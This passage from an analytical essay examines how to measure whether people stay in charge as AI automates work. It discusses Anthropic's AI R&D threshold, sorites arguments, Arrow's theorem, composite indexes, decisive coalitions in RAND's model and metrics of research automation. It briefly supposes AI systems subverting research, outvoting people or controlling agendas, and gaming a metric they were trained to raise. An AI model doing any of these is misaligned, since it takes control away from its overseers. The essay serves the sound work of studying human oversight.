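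However, the same 80% makes the first condition harder to meet. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect, which most naturally means the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI. If the old rate was 100 and the current one is 200, and AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100, the rate without AI would be 120, and the actual rate is only 1.67 times that. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, progress would have to reach about 267 to be double the expected rate. This assumes that the contributions add up, and Anthropic may have meant something looser. But on this reading METR's central estimates do not meet the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as before and AI is the main reason.

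### Questions that people can check

The numerical threshold made the dispute much more specific than one about whether people are still "in charge" of Anthropic's research, though it did not settle whether the company had crossed it. Someone who rejects Cotra's reading can say whether they dispute the index, the baseline, the cause or the meaning of "expect", and can often quantify the difference it makes.

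Anthropic could resolve some of these questions by editing the policy, for instance to name the three generations that set the baseline and to state whether the doubling must last a year. Outsiders could rerun the comparison using Epoch AI's own scores for the public models. Scores from future models will provide a test of nostalgebraist's explanation, because a single improvement in training should change the slope once, while AI that speeds up the development of better AI could steepen it again. A constant slope would be less informative, because on Cotra's account AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate.

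The cause of the acceleration is harder to check while Anthropic withholds the evidence, though METR can compare the private data with what the company publishes. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse (METR, 2026). The tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

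Anthropic can also change the threshold. In October 2024 it defined the corresponding threshold by the "rate of effective scaling", but the current definition refers to aggregate capabilities. Anthropic publishes such changes, but, as with the counts of code, only results under the same definition show a reliable trend.

As with a limit on AI-written code, measurement gives no reason to prefer a threshold of two to one of 1.9. But an early warning only has to come while there is still time to act, and a threshold of 1.5 might make that more likely, since METR's main interval starts there. Anthropic writes in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

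## Choosing and combining metrics

Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's threshold was over which figures to use and what to compare them with. A critic of the objection from counting can generalize from this and reply that measurement only moves the sorites argument about delegation to the choice of metric. The possible metrics themselves form series in which each differs only slightly from the next, and nothing in the records justifies stopping at any particular one.

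### More use and less control

Most published metrics of delegation measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them, and that it seems hard to find measures of adoption that clearly do.

Boudreaux's own habits illustrate the difficulty. He told RAND's interviewer that AI had in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to. But he also sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If he stopped doing this, AI's share of his code might not change.

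The post proposes adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job, or tests of how well they can predict what a system will do. In its example, an artist is empowered if she can realise a particular vision, and the post says that making pictures by prompting current AI systems is more like curation. A researcher could test this by asking people to describe the picture they want before they start, then comparing the description with the result.

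The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, but their answers may depend on when they are asked. Anthropic found that Claude's users tended to like potentially disempowering conversations, but tended to rate them poorly if the users seemed to have acted on the results. A survey on the day of the conversation and one a month later could give opposite results.

Any of these measures would show us something that AI's share of the code doesn't. But they also lengthen the list of metrics that somebody has to choose from.

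### How much can a person edit?

Even the phrase "written by AI" can refer to any of a long series of metrics. In an invented example, a company adds 1,000 functions (self-contained pieces of a program), all of the same length, to its software in a month. People wrote 200 of them from scratch. AI drafted the other 800, and engineers left 400 untouched. In the remaining 400, they changed between 1% and 100% of the characters, with four functions at each whole percentage.

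The loosest definition counts a function as written by AI if AI produced the first draft, even if an engineer then replaced every character. The next allows an engineer to replace up to 99% of the characters, the next up to 98%, and so on down to a definition that allows no edits.

| Largest edit permitted | Functions "written by AI" |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 50% |
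| 0% | 40% |

The loosest definition is clearly too loose, because it counts functions in which none of the AI's text survives. It also seems that if a definition is too loose, lowering the permitted edit by one percentage point can't fix it. Repeating this step 100 times implies that the strictest definition is too loose as well, which is absurd because that definition counts only functions that nobody edited.

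This is a sorites argument about metrics, and counting more carefully will not solve it, since the log already contains every edit. The choice of cutoff can also have consequences. The company may, for example, have promised to hold a review once AI writes half of its functions. It must then hold the review if it permits edits of 25%, but not if it permits edits of only 24%, because that lowers the share to 49.6%.

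The company could avoid choosing a cut-off for edits by counting the characters that survive from the AI's drafts, which gives 59.8%. But this count treats all characters alike. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" takes a single keystroke and may alter what the program does. Renaming every variable changes a lot of text without affecting what the program does. Deciding who wrote a function therefore seems to involve the kind of edit as well as the amount.

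### Vagueness about what to count

Philosophers distinguish these two problems. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) says a word can be vague because nobody has fixed a threshold, such as the height at which a person becomes tall. A word like "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. Égré credits the philosophers Alston and Burks with early descriptions of this second problem, which Alston called multidimensional vagueness. "In charge" has both problems. Someone might be in charge of a company's software because they choose its purpose, approve its code, or could take the work back, and each of these comes in degrees.

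Measuring one dimension can leave the others unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a mother who wonders whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index (his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres) and see whether it exceeds 30. Someone who weighs 90 kg and is 1.73 m tall scores 30.1. But the weight could be mostly muscle, so the exact number doesn't settle whether he is obese.

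More evidence sometimes settles a question of this sort. The encyclopedia gives the example of murder suspects with identical twins, whom detectives couldn't always tell apart until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. Some disputes about delegation metrics, such as whether a reviewer really reads what she approves, may likewise persist only because nobody has found the decisive evidence yet. But more evidence doesn't help with the 1,000 functions, because everyone already agrees on what the engineers changed.

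D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023) offers a theory of how such words work. Their example is "athletic", whose dimensions might be speed, agility and endurance. An aggregation function is a rule that takes everyone's scores on these dimensions and ranks people by how athletic they are overall. The context sets a standard, and anyone who ranks at least that high counts as athletic. The word can be vague because several standards, or several aggregation functions, are acceptable.

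If several aggregation functions are acceptable, comparisons become vague too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine comparing Bill, who has great muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, with a series of possible versions of Suzy. Her muscles and joints are always somewhat worse than his, but her heart gets slightly better with each version, going from worse than his to much better. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is not, but no single small improvement seems to make her at least as healthy as Bill.

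This is a problem for an objector who no longer tries to say when people lose control, only that they have less of it than last year. Suppose AI writes slightly less of a company's code this year, but the company now lets it release changes to some of its 200 systems without approval. People probably have more control overall than last year if this applies to one system, and less if it applies to all 200. It is hard to believe that adding any one system changes the answer from more control to less.

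### Why majority voting among metrics can fail

A company with several metrics might let the majority decide. In this invented example, it tracks three of them for three years.

| Metric | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work that AI does | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of AI's work that nobody reviews | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of spending that AI approves alone | 30% | 10% | 20% |

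Two of the three metrics rose in 2027, and two rose in 2028, so by majority vote delegation increased in both years. But two of the three were lower in 2028 than in 2026, so by the same rule delegation decreased over the whole period. The equally weighted average of the three metrics is 26.7% in every year.

The pattern is known as Condorcet's paradox, and it comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply this theory to words by treating each dimension as if it were a voter. In particular, they adapt a famous theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Applied to metrics of delegation, it concerns six conditions that we might want a rule for combining them to meet:

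1. The rule uses only the order of the cases on each metric. It ignores the size of the gaps and never compares a gap on one metric with a gap on another.
2. The overall ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of cases, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
3. The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of scores.
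4. If one case scores higher than another on every metric, it ranks higher overall.
5. The ranking of two cases against each other depends only on their own scores and not on those of any third case.
6. No single metric decides every comparison in which it ranks one case above another.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all six conditions if there are finitely many metrics and a finite number of cases to rank, with at least three cases. Majority voting breaks the second condition because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Under a stricter rule, delegation is at least as high in one year as in another only if it is at least as high on every metric. This rule also breaks the second condition because it leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair of the three years in the table.

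People seem to use words for overall health or athleticism successfully, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden infer that at least one condition doesn't apply to most such words, rather than that such talk is incoherent. They regard the fourth condition as almost incontestable and think the first and second are the best candidates to give up.

The first condition is too strict for percentages. A rise from 10% to 30% is twice as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a rule can use that information. If we can also say how much a percentage point on one metric is worth in percentage points on another, we can add the metrics up with weights, and weighted sums can meet the other five conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights are possible. If nothing singles out one of them, weighting avoids incoherence but leaves comparisons vague.

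Automation levels are harder to include in a sum because they only rank the amount of delegation. Suppose one lab is at AL4 and AI writes 40% of its code, while another is at AL3 and AI writes 60%. If we convert AL3 and AL4 to 60 and 80 points and average them with the code shares, the labs tie at 60. If we convert them to 75 and 80, the second lab leads 67.5 to 60. If we convert them to 36 and 64, the first leads 52 to 48. All three conversions preserve the order of the levels. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses such mixtures and cites a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that some seemingly plausible conditions on combining different types of scale are inconsistent.

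### The weight in a composite index

A composite index is a single number made by weighting and combining several metrics. To see how much the weights can matter, take an invented company whose board will hold a review when such an index reaches 50%. The index combines AI's share of the code, *A*, with the share of code changes that no person reads, *B*:

Index = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *B*

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. On 1 January 2027, *A* is 40% and rises by two percentage points a month, while *B* is 10% and rises by one. After *t* months the index is 10 + 30*w* + (1 + *w*)*t*, so it reaches 50 when *t* = (40 − 30*w*)/(1 + *w*).

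| Weight on AI's share of the code (*w*) | Months until the index reaches 50% | Date of the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | June 2027 |
| 0.75 | 10 | November 2027 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | May 2028 |
| 0.25 | 26 | March 2029 |
| 0 | 40 | May 2030 |

The weights alone can delay the review by almost three years, yet each small change in them seems unimportant. Raising *w* from 0.50 to 0.51, for example, brings the review forward by about nine days.

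The board could also multiply the metrics instead of adding them, another method D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss. With equal weights, the index is the square root of *A* × *B*, and it reaches 50% in September 2028, four months later than the sum. The two methods reflect different ideas about delegation. If people read every change, *B* is zero, so the product is zero however much of the code AI writes, while the sum is still half of AI's share.

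Some researchers try to derive an index from principles, so that less depends on taste. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems to promote. It starts from each person's chance of achieving each goal she might have, discounted for delay. It then states axioms, such as that a person has more power if she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses, and proves what kind of formula satisfies them. A person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her chances, each raised to the exponent ζ (zeta). Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has a power of 3, since 2³ is 8.

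Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out a great many formulas and require ζ to be greater than 1, but they don't fix its value, so someone still has to decide how much reliability matters. Suppose Ann can be sure of achieving either of two goals, and Ben has a 50% chance of achieving whichever of five goals he pursues. Ann's sum is 2 for any ζ. Ben's is 2.33 if ζ is 1.1, so he counts as more powerful than Ann, but 1.25 if ζ is 2, so he counts as less powerful. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

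### Which groups can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux's model for RAND represents a decision-making body by the coalitions that can get their way within it, rather than starting with AI's share of anything. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition with only one member is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) notes in its study of how to combine several agents' beliefs. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

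Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI systems replace the people one at a time.

| AI members | Coalitions of three people | Two people and one AI | One person and two AIs | Three AIs |
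| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change, so the replacements show up only in their membership. Before the third replacement, three people can pass a proposal without any AI system. After it, the remaining people need at least one AI system to pass a proposal, and the AI systems can pass one without a person for the first time.

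This supports the objection. In an assembly of 1,001 members, the 501st replacement would have the same effect, although it changes less than 0.1% of the membership. The tolerance premise is therefore false of "people can pass a proposal on their own". This threshold follows from the voting rule, so nobody needs an experiment to find it, as they would to find the exact point at which a company fails a drill.

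But AI systems could have a lot of influence long before that point. Suppose they always vote together, while each person votes as if tossing a coin. With ten AI members out of 1,001, the side they support wins about 62% of the time. With 30 it wins about 83% of the time, and with 100 it wins more than 99.9% of the time. AI's influence starts growing with the first few replacements, and the 501st adds almost nothing. A critic can therefore accept that the jump is real and still ask why we should measure formal power instead of influence.

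In the model, the end state of this process is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. If that coalition is one AI system, people have lost control. But a five-person committee that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, all five members, so it matters who the members are. Boudreaux told RAND that the end state might be permanent because the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

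Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions that reflect what makes decisions legitimate and reversible. In the committee of five, requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would allow two AI members, while requiring a majority of people in every minimal coalition would allow only one. Both rules can be stated exactly in the model, but choosing between them requires a view about how much human participation is enough.

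### Who counts as a participant

Anyone who applies the model must first list the participants and decide which of them are people. This can be hard even for the committee. Suppose it has three human and two AI members, and one of the people always votes as the AI systems do. People can still outvote the AIs according to the official list, but if we count that person as an extension of the AIs, they already have a majority. If she follows them 95% of the time, or 80%, we need to decide how often she must follow them to count as an extension, and the possible frequencies form another series of small steps.

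Several AI members may also amount to a single participant. If the two on the committee are copies of the same system and always vote together, we could treat them as one participant with two votes. This participant needs only one person to form a majority, so the minimal coalitions are the AI with any one of the three people, or all three people together. Although nobody's vote has changed, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to four, and the smallest has two members instead of three.

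An AI system may decide things even if it has no vote. Suppose five people choose between proposals that an AI system has picked from a longer list. If the analyst lists only the voters, every coalition is human. If she adds the AI system as a participant whose consent each proposal needs, every minimal coalition consists of the AI system and three people. Moon and Boudreaux clearly want to capture this kind of agenda control. They include it among three ways in which people can lose agency, along with removing people from decisions and giving AI systems decision-making power of their own.

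RAND's researchers are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Auditors will have to make these judgements about participants before they can count anything, and two audits of the same institution will be comparable only if their auditors make the judgements in the same way.

### Using fourteen metrics together

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They argue that none of them tracks this automation perfectly, and that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses.

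Some metrics concern the extent of automation, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how it divides its spending between labour and capital. Others concern the rate of progress, including whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes AI more capable. A third group concerns oversight, including how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions they give AI systems, and how often those systems try to subvert the research.

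Chan and colleagues give an example of reading two metrics together. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in what AI produces, that could be a serious concern. Either change alone would be less worrying, since a company might find more defects because it has started to look harder, or hand over more decisions because AI has become more reliable. Averaging the two metrics would hide whether both had risen, since a large rise in one and a fall in the other could give the same average as a moderate rise in both.

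They also separate automation from the oversight gap, their term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or by making researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because it can give researchers more time for checking and because AI systems leave much fuller records than people do.

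Measuring both automation and missed reviews addresses the complaint that measures of adoption don't distinguish good uses from bad. Suppose a lab's agents make 1,000 changes in a week, 200 of which need a person's review, and people review 150 of those. A year later the agents make 3,000 changes in a week. Because the agents have become more reliable, only 300 of these need review, and people review 290. Automation has tripled, while the number of changes that needed review but didn't get it has fallen from 50 to ten.

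Somebody has to decide which changes need review, and Chan and colleagues recognise that people will disagree about how to balance safety against cost. They therefore focus on how the need for oversight changes and avoid stating how much is needed in absolute terms. This makes their approach easier to use for following a trend than for deciding when the gap has become too large.

### Narrowing the choice of metric

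An objector can answer that the long list of possible metrics is less of a problem than it looks, because most of them are useless for any particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge a more precise version of a vague word by whether it is simple, fruitful and reasonably faithful to ordinary usage. By that standard, "written by AI" doesn't need a perfect definition. If the company wants to know how much of its software nobody on the staff understands, it should find out which functions nobody has read closely, and the number of characters engineers edited hardly matters.

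The purpose usually helps more with choosing the metrics than with setting their weights. A board that worries about losing the ability to work without AI might reasonably include both AI's share of the code and the share of changes that nobody reads, but it would still have to choose the weight *w*.

Outcomes can help set *w*. Suppose the company runs its drill without AI in many departments and compares the results with the two metrics. Each extra percentage point of AI-written code goes with a loss of 0.1 percentage points in the output that staff can restore, and each extra point of unread changes goes with a loss of 0.3. To predict the drill's results, unread changes should then count three times as much as AI-written code, so *w* should be 0.25.

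The results can even replace the threshold. At those rates, the changes in the two metrics together reduce the company's restorable output by ten points by July 2027, after which it can no longer restore 90% and fails the drill. The index is only 25% at that point, so a board that waited for it to reach 50% would hold its review 20 months too late.

This is a much better reason for choosing a weight than a board member's intuition, but the weight depends on the outcome the board cares about. If that were serious faults in released software instead, unread changes might matter ten times as much as AI's share of the code, and *w* would be about 0.09. The board must also be careful when inferring causes, since departments that read less of their code may do badly in drills for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. And it has to decide which outcomes matter, which brings back some of the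 disagreement about what being in charge involves.

### When every reasonable metric rises

The objector's best answer is that we often don't need to choose. Suppose the company again adds 1,000 functions in the month after the first count. Engineers leave 450 of the AI's drafts untouched, up from 400, and edit 400, the same number as before. AI's share rises by five percentage points under all 101 definitions, so people who disagree about the right definition can agree that AI wrote more of the code.

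Arrow's fourth condition supports this, since it requires a month that scores higher than another on every metric to rank higher overall. On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, a comparison is determinately true if it is true under every acceptable aggregation function, so "AI does more of the work than last year" can be determinately true even if "AI does most of the work" isn't. In the composite index example, both metrics rise every month, so the index rises too, whatever the weight.

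Reasonable metrics may disagree, as they did in the example with three metrics over three years. The more metrics people consider reasonable, the more likely it is that at least one will fall. Even if all the metrics rise, they may do so for the same irrelevant reason. For example, if a company starts to log its AI systems' work more thoroughly, every share based on the log may go up. And a rise in every metric of delegation would not show that people have less control, unless some of the metrics also measure control.

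It can also settle some questions about how much delegation is too much. If a company is past every reasonable threshold on every reasonable metric, it has delegated too much, and if it is below all of them, it hasn't. Between these clear cases is a range where reasonable metrics disagree. The boundaries of that range are also vague, because "reasonable" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning.

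A board can work with a range of weights more easily than the critic suggests. Suppose its members agree only that *w* should be between 0.25 and 0.75. The index will then reach 50% between November 2027 and March 2029, and a cautious board can hold its review at the earlier date. If someone argues that 0.76 is just as reasonable as 0.75, extending the range makes the review about a week earlier. The choice of weight is still somewhat arbitrary, but the board can work out how much it affects the date. The board also has to choose the weight only once, while the decision to delegate a little more comes up every month.

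### When a metric becomes a target

That advantage disappears if people keep revising the metric. Suppose the company promises that AI will write no more than 60% of its functions. At first it counts a function as AI-written if people change no more than 50% of the AI's draft, and by that measure the share is exactly 60%. Engineers then gradually leave more of the AI's drafts untouched and write less from scratch. Each time the share is about to exceed 60%, the company lowers the permitted edit by one percentage point. After 50 revisions, AI drafts every function and people leave 60% of the drafts untouched, but the reported share has stayed at 60%. No single revision seems worth objecting to, so in this case the sorites argument does apply to the metric.

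According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Fixing the measure's definition doesn't prevent this. If the company counted only untouched functions toward AI's share, engineers could reduce that share to zero by changing one character in each function. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person could lead an institution to appoint someone who always agrees with the AI systems.

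AI systems could distort a metric in the same way if their developers trained them to raise it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that formal measures of power may be unsuitable as goals for AI, and gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. A measure that counted only what the buttons could do would rate this person as enormously powerful. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly avoids the problem because it uses a model of how people behave, including the limits of what they know, but its accuracy then depends on the accuracy of that model.

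Using several metrics offers some protection, because a trick that improves one often leaves the others unchanged. The engineers who alter one character in every function can reduce AI's measured share of the code without spending any longer reading it. A record of how they spend their time, which is one of the metrics Chan and colleagues recommend, would show that their reading time had not increased.
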